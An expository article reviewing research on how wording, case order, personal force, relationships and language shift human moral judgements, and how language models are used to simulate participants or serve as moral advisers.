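# Simulating How Human Moral Judgement Changes with Context in Language Models

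## Moral judgement, context and simulated participants

Moral judgement is the evaluation of an act or a person as right or wrong. Psychologists commonly study it with vignettes, short written situations that participants read before saying what they would do or how wrong someone else's conduct was. The answers depend on the act and on its context, meaning anything else in the situation or the question that could change the judgement. Researchers now give the same kind of vignette to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, some to learn how the models judge and others in the hope of using them in place of human participants.

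### One dilemma in four versions

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, wrote several versions of each of 302 dilemmas. In one dilemma, about hostages, the respondent chooses between "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader". Each version describes the situation differently but offers the same two answers.

| Version | What the description contains |
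|---|---|
| Neutral | A criminal gang is holding a group of hostages at an unknown location. Killing the gang's leader is the only way to save them. |
| Further deaths prevented | As in the neutral version, plus a clause: the killing could also prevent innocent deaths and more crimes by the gang. |
| Terrified screams | As in the neutral version, plus a recording on which the hostages scream and plead for help. |
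| Your own family | As in the neutral version, but the hostages are your family. |

In every row one person kills another to free captives, yet most readers will feel a stronger pull towards the killing in the last three rows than in the first. Two terms make that pull measurable. The base judgement is the judgement of the neutral version. The contextual shift is the judgement of a changed version minus the base judgement. Suppose that 40 of 100 people would kill the leader in the neutral version, and 52 of another 100 would do so for their own family. The base judgement is then 40% and the contextual shift is +12 percentage points. In symbols, for a vignette x, a change v and the rule-breaking answer a\*:

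shift = p(a\* | v(x)) − p(a\* | x)

Here p is the share of people who choose the rule-breaking answer, or the probability a model assigns to it. The same subtraction works for both, so people and models can be compared. (Nearly all of the 22 models that Sauter and Schirmer tested moved towards breaking the rule.) The two groups in the example consist of different people because somebody who has just answered the neutral version may notice the change and stick to their earlier answer to be consistent.

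The hostage question asks for a choice, which is not quite a moral verdict. A father may say that he would kill to save his family and still think it wrong. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled results from 109 published articles and left out studies that asked only for a choice or a preference. Other researchers count both kinds of answer as judgements, so it helps to check which one a study collected.

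### Three kinds of change

A change to a vignette may reword the same facts, add a morally relevant fact, or alter the format of the question.

Restatement is easiest to see in the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a lever would divert it to a side track where it would kill one. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) describes an experiment in which people agreed more readily with pulling the lever when the wording was about saving the five than when it was about killing the one. Every participant knew that five would live and one would die if the lever was pulled. A framing effect is a change in judgement that comes only from describing the same facts in different words. Some philosophers and psychologists use the term more widely to include, for instance, effects of the order in which people read several cases. There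 is also a dispute about whether two wordings ever carry exactly the same information, since a speaker who chooses "saved" over "killed" may be hinting at a recommendation.

Adding facts to a case is different from reframing it. McDonald and colleagues excluded experiments that changed the facts, such as a trolley problem with 5 workers in one version and 15 in the other, because they did not consider the results true framing effects. By that test, the "further deaths prevented" version of the hostage dilemma is not a pure framing effect either, since the neutral version does not mention the gang's future crimes. Someone who refuses to kill for the hostages alone, but agrees once other innocent lives are at stake, has received an additional reason and may be consistent. Sauter and Schirmer present the added clause as making a benefit explicit, and a reader of the neutral version could have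 guessed that a gang without its leader would do less harm. But guessing at a benefit gives a weaker reason to kill than being told of it, and the size of the shift in judgement cannot show how much came from emphasis and how much from the new reason.

The family version also adds a fact, but people disagree about whether that fact is a moral reason. Some think we owe more to those close to us, while others think a stranger's life counts just as much.

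The screams are harder to classify. Any reader can infer that hostages are frightened, so the recording mostly makes vivid what the neutral text implies, and in that respect it resembles a framing. But it also confirms suffering that the killing would end. Emotion unrelated to the act is a separate case. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) gave the narrator of a situation a good or bad mood unrelated to the act. This systematically shifted the ratings of language models but not those of human annotators. Reports of findings about "emotional context" should therefore specify whose emotion it was and whether the act would affect it.

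Format changes, such as reordering the answers, relabelling them or moving the instructions, leave the story unchanged. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave Llama 2 7B, a small chatbot model from Meta, dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences about whom to spare were almost entirely reversed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) varied the story and the question separately. They retold conflicts from an internet forum, for example in the third person instead of the first, and changed the question, for example by requesting the explanation before the verdict. Changing the question had the larger effect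 on the verdicts of the four models they tested. Some format changes, such as question order, also affect people's judgements, but nobody expects new labels to reverse a person's view about who should die.

### How a language model produces a judgement

A researcher writes a prompt, the text that goes into the model. For the hostage dilemma, the prompt contains the description, a question and the two possible answers. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program repeats this until the answer is complete. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

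Because answers are drawn at random, the same prompt can produce a refusal the first time and a killing the second, so researchers sample many answers. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 for each version of each dilemma: three phrasings of the question, two orders of the answers and ten repetitions of each combination. They ran each scenario in a separate session so that the model's input contained no earlier dilemmas. If 18 of the 60 answers choose the killing, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of roughly six percentage points. That margin is one reason for averaging over many vignettes.

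Sampling is not the only route. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, also read the probabilities directly. For a prompt s with permitted answers c₁ to cₖ, the share of answer i is

pᵢ = p(cᵢ | s) / [p(c₁ | s) + … + p(cₖ | s)]

If the model puts probability 0.3 on "kill", 0.5 on "refuse" and 0.2 on all other text, the shares of valid answers are 37.5% and 62.5%. Repeated sampling would approach the same split if invalid answers were discarded. A third method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. The methods can give different results, and only the third involves asking about people. A figure of 30% from sampling describes the model's answers, and reading it as 30 people in 100 is an assumption that needs support from human data.

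Training affects that spread. A base model has learned only to continue text, and its probabilities tend to cover the variety of things that people write. A chat-tuned model is trained further to be a helpful assistant, which tends to concentrate probability on one preferred response. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their chat-tuned counterparts on questions that large groups of people had answered. A model scores 100 if it matches the human distribution of answers perfectly and 0 if it predicts no better than an even spread. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning made the match worse above a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Normalised entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers divide evenly. With two answers, 0.8 corresponds to a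 split of about 76 to 24.

Contested moral dilemmas often lie beyond that point. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey of 132 people, respondents split between 30–70 and 70–30 on 12 of the 20 neutral dilemmas. Across all questions together, however, Hu and colleagues found that tuned versions of models with more than ten billion parameters consistently did better than base models, apparently because they follow instructions better. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores themselves are out of date.

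### Simulated participants and their uses

A simulated participant is a language model set up to answer as a human research participant would. Aher and colleagues did this with short prompts. In one, Ms. Olson is asked whether a sentence is grammatical, and the text ends just before her answer, which the model supplies. Changing the title and surname creates a new participant. For the hostage dilemma, the prompt would describe Ms. Olson reading about the kidnapping and end just before her choice.

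Many researchers use a fuller description, or persona. In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) generate 50 personas at a time, including a 63-year-old tatami maker in Kurashiki who left school at fifteen. Such detail does not guarantee realism. When Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, most of those simulated by the newer models gave exactly correct figures. Aher and colleagues call this kind of systematic gap between simulated and real people a distortion.

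Pilot studies are the least demanding use of simulated participants. Hazra and colleagues read the reasoning that the model writes before each answer, rather than relying on the answers themselves, and look for questions that different personas interpret differently. One survey question asked how much people trust scientists. A scientist reads it as a question about colleagues, while someone who thinks that science has become political reads it as a question about politics, and both may tick the same box. Moral vignettes can also be read in different ways. A reader may doubt that the gang would free anyone after its leader's death, and Sauter and Schirmer had to tell their human participants not to assume details missing from the text. A simulated pilot can reveal such differences in interpretation even if no real person would answer as the persona did.

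Prediction is a much more demanding use of simulated participants, because their answers have to be right. A researcher, or an official testing a policy announcement, might use them to estimate how a population will react, at a fraction of the cost of a survey. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models' answers diverged from people's when small edits to an item greatly changed its meaning, even with Centaur, a model specially trained on data from psychology experiments. They advise checking against human answers for every new application. Their objection is especially relevant here because a contextual shift is a response to a small edit.

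Researchers also use human data to evaluate assistants. The model answers without a persona, and the researcher tests whether it weighs a situation as people do. This has practical interest because, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva note, people increasingly turn to language models for guidance on everyday moral problems. But agreement with people may not be the right test for that role. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar suspect in *Beyond Verdicts* that such tests may miss the reasoning a moral adviser needs.

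### Simulators and advisers

A simulator should reproduce the shifts that people show, including mistaken ones. If people approve of diverting the trolley more often when the text says "save" than when it says "kill", the simulator should show a gap in the same direction and of about the same size. A model that gave the same answer under both wordings would simulate people badly, even if that answer were sensible.

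The same steadiness seems desirable in an adviser. Demaree-Cotton argues that a framing effect involves error even when nobody knows the correct answer. If a person would call the diversion wrong under one wording and right under another, and the wording makes no moral difference, then at least one of the judgements is false. An adviser with this habit would give opposite advice to two people with the same problem because they had described it differently. Aher and colleagues similarly note that distortions may be welcome in some applications. For example, a teacher may prefer a model with less gender bias than its training data contain. But a model that showed no gender differences could not simulate the ones that psychologists have observed in people.

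An adviser should still take context into account. Sauter and Schirmer warn that a model that sticks rigidly to rules may fail to distinguish a routine act from an urgent necessity. If the death of the gang's leader would save further lives, that is a reason, and advice that ignored it would be poor. The adviser's judgement should shift as far as the reason warrants, which may be more or less than people's judgements actually shift.

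The family version has no such agreed answer. A simulator can settle this by counting what people choose, but for an adviser, someone has to decide how much partiality towards one's own family is acceptable. Sauter and Schirmer point out that people's moral frameworks conflict on such questions. They suggest that the answer may depend on the system's role: a legal system might need to reduce the influence of family ties, while a personal assistant might reflect the values of the person it serves.

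## Which changes of context move human moral judgement, and by how much

Researchers need to know which shifts people show in their moral judgement, whether they want a model to copy those shifts or to avoid people's mistakes. Psychologists have reported many. Some are robust, having appeared repeatedly in samples of several hundred people or more. Others are real but small, and some are doubtful because they rest on a single experiment or failed to replicate.

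Psychologists usually report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For yes-or-no answers near an even split, those values correspond to shifts of roughly 9, 22 and 35 percentage points.

### Wording

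In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group read descriptions of the results in terms of people saved, and the other in terms of people dying.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
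|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| "Die" | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead, so the two certain programmes have the same result, and so do the two gambles. Yet support for the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points.

The effect has replicated well. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read one problem about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown, in opposite wordings. On the first problem they read, 79% of the philosophers took the gamble when the wording was "die" and 32% when it was "saved", compared with 83% and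 43% of the others. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists another successful replication by Otterbring and colleagues in 2021, with both real and hypothetical diseases. Klein and colleagues retested 13 effects, including gain and loss framing, in laboratories and online. They concluded in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) that whether an effect replicated depended more on the effect itself than on the sample or setting.

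The psychologist David Mandel objected that the two wordings may differ in meaning. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 will die" as "at least 400", it is sensible to prefer certainty under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Joe and Leif repeated the experiment with precise numbers in *Exactly* (2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, and still found the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that Mandel's reading should produce the same pattern whether participants see a problem first or second, since the words are the same. In their data, answers to the second problem moved towards those that the opposite wording had produced on the first.

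The average effect is much smaller than the famous percentages suggest. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared a positive with a negative description of the same moral options. When different people read each description, the effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). But small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, which suggests that journals or researchers had left them unpublished. After the team added 93 estimated results to stand in for the missing studies, the effect fell to d = 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28), or from about 22 percentage points to about 10.

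The correction is plausible because the experiments were small, averaging about 178 participants per effect. With two equal groups, a study of that size would detect a true effect of 0.22 less than a third of the time, so many honest attempts would have found no significant effect. But the method assumes that the gap in the literature comes from unpublished studies, so 0.22 is better read as a cautious estimate than as the true value.

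The pooled figure is also weaker evidence about moral judgement in general than it appears, because about 85% of the effects came from the disease problem or a close variant of it. The original problem gave d = 0.55, and all other scenarios together gave d = 0.46. In the disease problem, people also choose which programme they favour, which is not clearly a moral judgement. McDonald and colleagues counted medical decisions made on behalf of others as moral judgements, while Demaree-Cotton left the 1981 study out of her survey.

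*Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) is the source of the trolley result already mentioned, in which pulling the lever got more support under "save" than under "kill". The paper noted that the presence and strength of such effects seemed to depend on the set of problems, so one should not expect the same shift from every vignette. To limit such wording effects, *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) rewrote 46 published dilemmas so that both words appear in the explanation of the proposed action and neither appears in the final question.

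Judgements shifted much more in an experiment that spelled out the consequences of doing nothing. In *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016) gave 299 people one trolley-type dilemma each. Some read the usual text, in which one workman will die and five will live if they act, and judged whether acting was appropriate. Others read a fuller text, which added that five will die and one will live if they do not act, and judged which option was more appropriate. The share choosing to save the five was 27% with the usual text and 83% with the fuller one. Even when saving the five required pushing somebody to his death, the share rose from 10% to 77%.

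The extra sentences may not explain all of this, because the question also changed. The new question offers a choice between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. It describes letting people die as a sacrifice, which treats it as equivalent to killing, but many people who refuse to push do so because they see a difference between the two. The result is a strong warning about question wording, but the experiment needs to be repeated with the description and the question varied separately.

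Changing a single label has given weaker results. Durham, Rosen and Gronlund (2024), in *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*, had 306 people in Oklahoma and Britain read a summary of the 1921 attack on Black residents of Tulsa. The summary called the attack a "riot", a "massacre" or an "event". Durham and colleagues expected "riot" to increase the blame placed on Black Tulsans, and it did among participants who already knew the history. Among those who did not, "massacre" produced the most blame for Black Tulsans, the reverse of the prediction. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and the label made no significant difference to the blame placed on White Tulsans, so modellers have reason to doubt the effect.

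### Order

The usual test of order effects pairs two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, pulling a lever saves five people. In the footbridge case, the only way to save them is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of the push, but fewer approve of pulling the lever if they judge the footbridge case first. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues (2008), whose results Demaree-Cotton tabulates, 94% called turning the trolley acceptable when they judged it first and 78% when they judged it after the footbridge case. Acceptance of the push hardly changed, at 46% and 48%.

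Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, proposed as a general rule that order changes judgements of an act only if people normally accept that act and one they normally reject comes immediately before it. In their experiment, the share saying the trolley should not be turned rose from 32% to 68% when less acceptable cases came first. With 25 people in each order, that 36-point shift is a very rough estimate.

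Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment gives better numbers. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (d = 0.62). The footbridge case averaged 5.5 when first and 5.2 when second (d = 0.18), so its rating does move slightly towards the milder rating of the switch case. An experiment with a few dozen people could not have detected a shift that small, and a simulation that kept the footbridge rating fixed would be slightly wrong.

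*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups, even though philosophers know these cases and may well guess which one is coming next. One pair of cases contrasted snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. Among participants with doctorates in ethics, 38% judged the two equally bad when the snatching came first, and 17% when the failure to help came first.

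The 2015 study tested whether careful thought would remove the order effects. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order effects were no smaller. Specialists in ethics shifted at least as much as other philosophers. When the switch case came first, 26% of the ethics specialists rated it the same as the case paired with it, compared with 56% when it came second.

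One finding from the 2012 study did not replicate in 2015. In 2012, the order of the cases also affected how many philosophers endorsed the general principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Endorsement was 62% with one order and 46% with the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference in the opposite direction and well within chance. The order of cases reliably affects judgements of those cases, but it is doubtful that it affects which principles people endorse.

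The order of cases also affects judgement outside the trolley problem. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training. In one, 199 participants acted as a judge deciding whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life on the premises so that his organs could save two others. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% granted the application if they read it first, but only 39% did if they had already considered the same application from a patient with long-term depression. The depression case was unpopular whether it came first or second.

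Another of their studies produced a shift in the opposite direction. About 200 people acted as jurors in two cases of shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a crewmate. In the milder case, the crew drew lots and the captain, who lost, consented to die. In the harsher one, the captain and mate secretly chose the apprentice and killed him. Participants rated how reasonable the sailors' defence was, from 0 to 100. The defence in the harsher case scored 51.5 when participants judged that case first, but judging the milder case beforehand lowered the score to 36.2.

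This fits poorly with the rule Wiegmann and colleagues proposed, because the judgement that changed was of the less acceptable case, which followed a more acceptable one. It also means a simulator cannot simply move each answer towards the previous one. Most participants (61%) said the first case had not influenced them.

Rearranging facts within a single story matters much less. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, gave 37 students 64 everyday stories in which someone might hurt another person. The students read about the person's intention either before or after the outcome, then chose a punishment from 0 to 6. Punishment for a harmful intention averaged 3.86 when the intention came last and 3.74 when it came first. When the outcome was harmless, punishment averaged 1.69 if the outcome came last and 1.86 if it came first. People give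 slightly more weight to whatever they read last, but these differences are tiny on a seven-point scale.

### The act and the people involved

Moral judgements of the lever and the push differ by more than most of the shifts above, and the two cases differ in several respects. One is personal force, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues define as force that the agent's own muscles generate and apply to the victim. Another is intention, since the man on the bridge is used as a means of stopping the trolley, while the man on the side track dies as a side effect. These are strictly features of the act, not its context, but a simulator that failed to reproduce their effects would hardly be credible on subtler changes.

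Schwitzgebel and Cushman separated the effect of pushing the victim from the effect of using him as a means by adding a version in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops him into the trolley's path. The victim is still a means, but nobody pushes him. Average badness was 5.3 for the push, 4.5 for the drop and 3.7 for the switch. Removing the push lowered the rating by 0.8 (d = 0.48), and making the death a side effect instead of a means lowered it by another 0.8 (d = 0.50). With about 1,400 participants, the study provides some of the clearest evidence that both features affect moral judgement.

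Kusev and colleagues also found a strong effect of personal force. The odds of choosing to save the five were one-fifth as high when this required a push. Whether the setting was a track or a footbridge made no significant difference. This comparison cannot properly test whether intention matters, because in their track version the lone workman's body stops the trolley, so he is a means of saving the five, as the person on the footbridge is.

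Christensen and colleagues varied four features across their rewritten dilemmas: personal force, intention, whether the person deciding would benefit, and whether the victim would have died anyway. Judgements changed with all four and with combinations of them. The Spanish-language ratings deserve some trust because the rewriting removed accidental cues. In an older version of one dilemma, for example, the man to be sacrificed was the foreman of a nuclear plant with suspected safety failings, which made killing him easier to accept than killing an innocent stranger.

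When lives are not at stake, intention can affect moral judgement more than any other factor. In the stories that Leloup and colleagues used, an intention to harm raised the average punishment from 0.89 to 3.80. A harmful outcome raised it less, from 1.77 to 2.92.

Evidence on social relationships is harder to interpret. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron (1996) had each participant rate three versions of a story in which Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. The two were strangers in one version, acquaintances in another and friends in the third. Demaree-Cotton reports that 88% judged the lie to a friend worse than the lie to a stranger when the stranger version came first, but only 66% did when the friend version came first. The direction is clear, since a majority drew the distinction in either order, but the percentages do not measure how much worse the lie became.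 Because each participant saw the relationship change between versions, some may also have concluded that it was supposed to matter.

Lying to a friend also differs from killing on behalf of one's family, as in the hostage dilemma, because friendship makes the betrayal worse, whereas family ties give a motive for the killing. Christensen and colleagues cite work by Tassy and colleagues in which closeness to the potential victim affected judgement more than the number of people saved. That finding is about closeness to the person who would die, so applying it to closeness to the people who would be rescued requires further evidence.

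Making the reader the agent can also change moral judgement, in a direction that is hard to predict. Demaree-Cotton reports an experiment by Tobia and colleagues about whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one person to save others. Among people who were not philosophers, 19% said yes when the agent was "you" and 53% when it was "Jim". Among philosophers the pattern reversed, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change of agent is irrelevant, because readers know a good deal about their own abilities and motives and nothing about Jim's. Anyone simulating participants should keep the pronoun constant unless they are studying its effect.

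### Emotion inside and outside the story

The hostages' screams are part of the situation the participant is judging. *It's not right but it's permitted*, a paper on the wording of moral questions, reviews earlier work and describes the effect of a highly emotional tone as significant but subtle. Tone influenced how wrong an act seemed and how willing people were to perform it. Leloup and colleagues also cite findings that readers hold an agent more responsible when a text uses emotional rather than abstract terms. These summaries support a small effect but give no figure that a simulation could aim for.

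In 2015, Landy and Goodwin pooled the experiments on whether disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell in the room, makes an act seem morally worse. McDonald and colleagues report that the pooled effect was weaker than many moral psychologists had claimed.

The evidence on pleasant smells is also inconsistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe an experiment by Tobia, Chapman and Stich in which the smell of a cleaning product shifted the judgements of philosophers and non-philosophers by about the same amount, but in different directions. When an effect changes direction between groups, it is hard to tell a real interaction from noise without a prediction made in advance.

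These experiments resemble work on priming, in which researchers expose people to a cue and look for its influence on a later, unrelated task. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, priming research has suffered spectacular failures of replication, while research on framing effects still looks very solid. The replications suggest that people respond to how a case is described and to the case they have just judged, but there is little good evidence that they respond to the smell of the room. A simulated participant whose verdicts changed with an unrelated smell would probably resemble people less closely.

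### Judging in a foreign language

People are more willing to push the man off the bridge when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. Costa and colleagues first reported this with several combinations of languages. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 105 students in Italy, who read the dilemmas in Italian or in a language they were learning, English or German. Of those who read in Italian, 12.8% judged the push appropriate, compared with 40% of those who read in a foreign language. For the switch case, the figures were 53.8% and 67.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

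That null result is weak evidence against an effect, because with so few participants a 14-point difference is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than 30 points. The second experiment, with 152 students in China, is more convincing. Approval of the push was 9.7% in Chinese and 22.2% in English, while approval of pulling the lever was 56.5% and 56.7%. The effect of language also differed between the dilemmas in ratings on a seven-point scale. The effect in the footbridge dilemma therefore looks dependable, but its size differed by a factor of two between the experiments.

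Misunderstanding could explain the foreign-language result only if the footbridge text was far harder to read than an easy question about taking a bus or a train, which Geipel and colleagues included to check comprehension. About 87% gave the expected answer to that question in Italian and 92% in a foreign language. People who guess give each answer about half the time, so guessing would raise a figure of 13% considerably and leave one of 54% almost unchanged, which is roughly the pattern in the data. But for guessing alone to raise approval of the push from 13% to 40%, nearly three-quarters of the foreign-language group would have had to guess. Guessing at that rate would have lowered their score on the easy question to about 60%.

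The Chinese experiment also measured distress. Reading in English lowered distress for both dilemmas by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but changed judgements only of the footbridge dilemma. The reduced distress did not statistically explain that change. The order of the two dilemmas, which were separated by an unrelated question, made no difference. This fits the claim that one case affects another only when it comes immediately before it, although the experiment was not designed to test that claim.

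### Which shifts a simulation should reproduce

The most useful targets are shifts with a known direction and a tolerably precise size.

| Change | Shift in human judgement | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| "Die" instead of "saved" in the disease problem | 40 to 50 points towards the gamble in the experiments above; smaller on average | Robust |
| Footbridge judged before switch | Switch rated 1.0 point worse out of 7 | Robust |
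| Switch judged before footbridge | Footbridge rated 0.3 of a point less bad | Small |
| Push instead of trapdoor | 0.8 of a point worse | Robust |
| Victim a means instead of a side effect | 0.8 of a point worse | Robust |
| Friend deceived instead of stranger | 66% to 88% judge it worse | Clear direction, uncertain size |
| Foreign language, footbridge | 12 to 27 points more approval | Repeated, uncertain size |
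| Foreign language, switch | No reliable shift | Probably close to zero |
| Emotional tone of the story | Subtle | Small |
| Unrelated smells and disgust | Weak or inconsistent | Doubtful |

The rows with little or no shift are as useful as the others. A model that became more willing to pull the lever in every foreign language would fail the comparison, even if it reproduced the footbridge result.

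### How stable one person's judgement is

All these figures describe groups. They do not reveal how many individuals would change their minds. Suppose that a share p₁ of people approve under one wording and p₂ under another, and that each person has a fixed answer to each wording. The share who would answer differently must then lie between

|p₁ − p₂| and the smaller of p₁ + p₂ and 2 − p₁ − p₂

For the disease problem, with 72% and 22%, anywhere from 50% to 94% of people would switch, 50% being the figure if they all switch in the same direction. Demaree-Cotton calculated an average difference of about 20 points across many framing and order experiments and concluded that roughly 80% of judgements would stay the same. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups does not show how likely a particular person's judgement is to depend on the frame. The formula supports their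 objection, because 80% is the most that could have stayed the same. Demaree-Cotton herself notes that the 20% could mean either that everyone is swayed occasionally or that a fifth of people are swayed every time.

Separating those possibilities requires a retest, in which the same person judges the same vignette again after an interval. The experiments described above did not include one. Asking people how firm their views are is a poor substitute. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the study, but they showed order effects no smaller than those of the other philosophers.

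Retest figures matter because nobody can predict a person's answers better than that person repeats them. Imagine someone who would approve of pulling the lever on 80 occasions out of 100. The best possible prediction is "approves", and it will be wrong one time in five. Two separate answers from this person will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). More generally, if a group's answers to a yes-or-no question agree with their own earlier answers at a rate r, and each answer is given afresh and not from memory, the average accuracy of any simulation of those individuals can be no higher than

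(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 90% allows about 95% accuracy, and an agreement of 68% allows 80%.

Instability also complicates measuring a shift in one person. The person in the example would give different answers to two versions of a vignette 32% of the time even if the change of context had no effect. An experiment on individual shifts therefore needs a comparison group that judges the neutral version twice. Only changes beyond that group's rate can be attributed to context. The interval between the two judgements should be long enough for people to forget their first answer.

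Individual wavering affects group averages much less because it tends to cancel out, but the averages still have sampling error. With 100 people per version and answers near an even split, the standard error of a contextual shift is about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the original disease effect, but not to distinguish a 10-point shift, the size that remains after McDonald and colleagues' correction, from no shift.

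## Why human judgements shift, and models that state the reasons as weights

Nobody has measured how people respond to every possible change of context, so a simulation that must handle new vignettes needs an explanation of why judgements shift. Psychologists offer several, and researchers have turned some into formulas that give each reason for or against an act a numerical weight.

### Feelings, outcomes and relationships

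The psychologist Joshua Greene explains moral judgement as a contest between fast feeling and slow calculation. In his account, the thought of pushing a man off a bridge provokes immediate aversion, while the thought of pulling a lever makes it easier to weigh the number of lives. Anything that weakens the aversion should therefore make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The evidence is mixed. People do object more to a killing that takes personal force, but in the foreign-language experiment, lower distress did not explain why more people approved of the push.

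Jonathan Haidt gave intuition a larger role in 2001, arguing that people usually reach a verdict by intuition and reason about it afterwards, mostly to justify it. If he is right, vivid suffering should shift judgement strongly, and telling people to think harder should have little effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results fit the second prediction, since participants told to reflect showed order effects as large as those of other participants.

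In 2013, Fiery Cushman distinguished between the value people attach to actions and the value they attach to outcomes. For example, someone may flinch at pretending to stab a friend with a rubber knife, even though nobody will get hurt, because they dislike the action itself. This distinction differs from Greene's because both kinds of value can involve feeling. It predicts that people will be more willing to break a rule when a text draws attention to good results, and less willing when it dwells on the act.

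Tage Rai and Alan Fiske (2011) argue that moral duties come from relationships, so an act that is a duty towards a brother can be an intrusion towards a stranger. Their theory predicts that replacing the hostages with the reader's family will change the judgement, even if the number of lives at stake is the same.

Sauter and Schirmer drew on these ideas when they modified the hostage dilemma and similar dilemmas. In their survey of people, the share of rule-breaking answers rose by 12.2 percentage points when the victim was someone close, by 10.5 when the text made suffering vivid and by 8.3 when it spelled out a benefit. Each theory predicted a rise and each version produced one, so the survey cannot show which theory is right.

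A sharper test would use a case where the theories predict different results. In the footbridge case, feeling usually makes people less willing to accept killing the man. Here, the hostages' screams arouse sympathy for the people the killing would save, so feeling makes people more willing to accept it. A vivid description of the gang leader's death should reduce that willingness if feeling drives the shift, but change nothing if people respond only to the number of lives or to family ties.

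People may also use different methods on different occasions. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, varied the stakes in two dilemmas. The higher the stakes, the more people switched from following a general rule to a more effortful way of judging. That makes sense if mental effort is limited. A theory that fails on grave cases may therefore still be right about how people judge trivial ones.

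### Consistency as an explanation of order effects

Order effects need a separate explanation, because the facts in a vignette are the same whatever came before it. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell attribute these effects to consistency reasoning. Someone who has just condemned the push sees no morally relevant difference between it and the lever, wants to treat like cases alike, and so thinks worse of the lever. On this account, the shift may even be an improvement.

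Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, object that order data do not show consistency reasoning. None of the three papers that Kumar and Campbell cite looked at it. The papers show that the order of cases changes ratings, but other processes would also have this effect. Horne, Powell and Spino, for instance, present evidence that people update their beliefs unequally when a new case gives them new information. Wiegmann and Waldmann propose that one case makes part of another's causal structure stand out. After reading the footbridge case, a reader may notice that pulling the lever also sends a trolley into a man.

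To separate these ideas, researchers could have people read the footbridge case without judging it. They would have no earlier verdict to be consistent with, unless they formed one silently, but the causal structure would still stand out.

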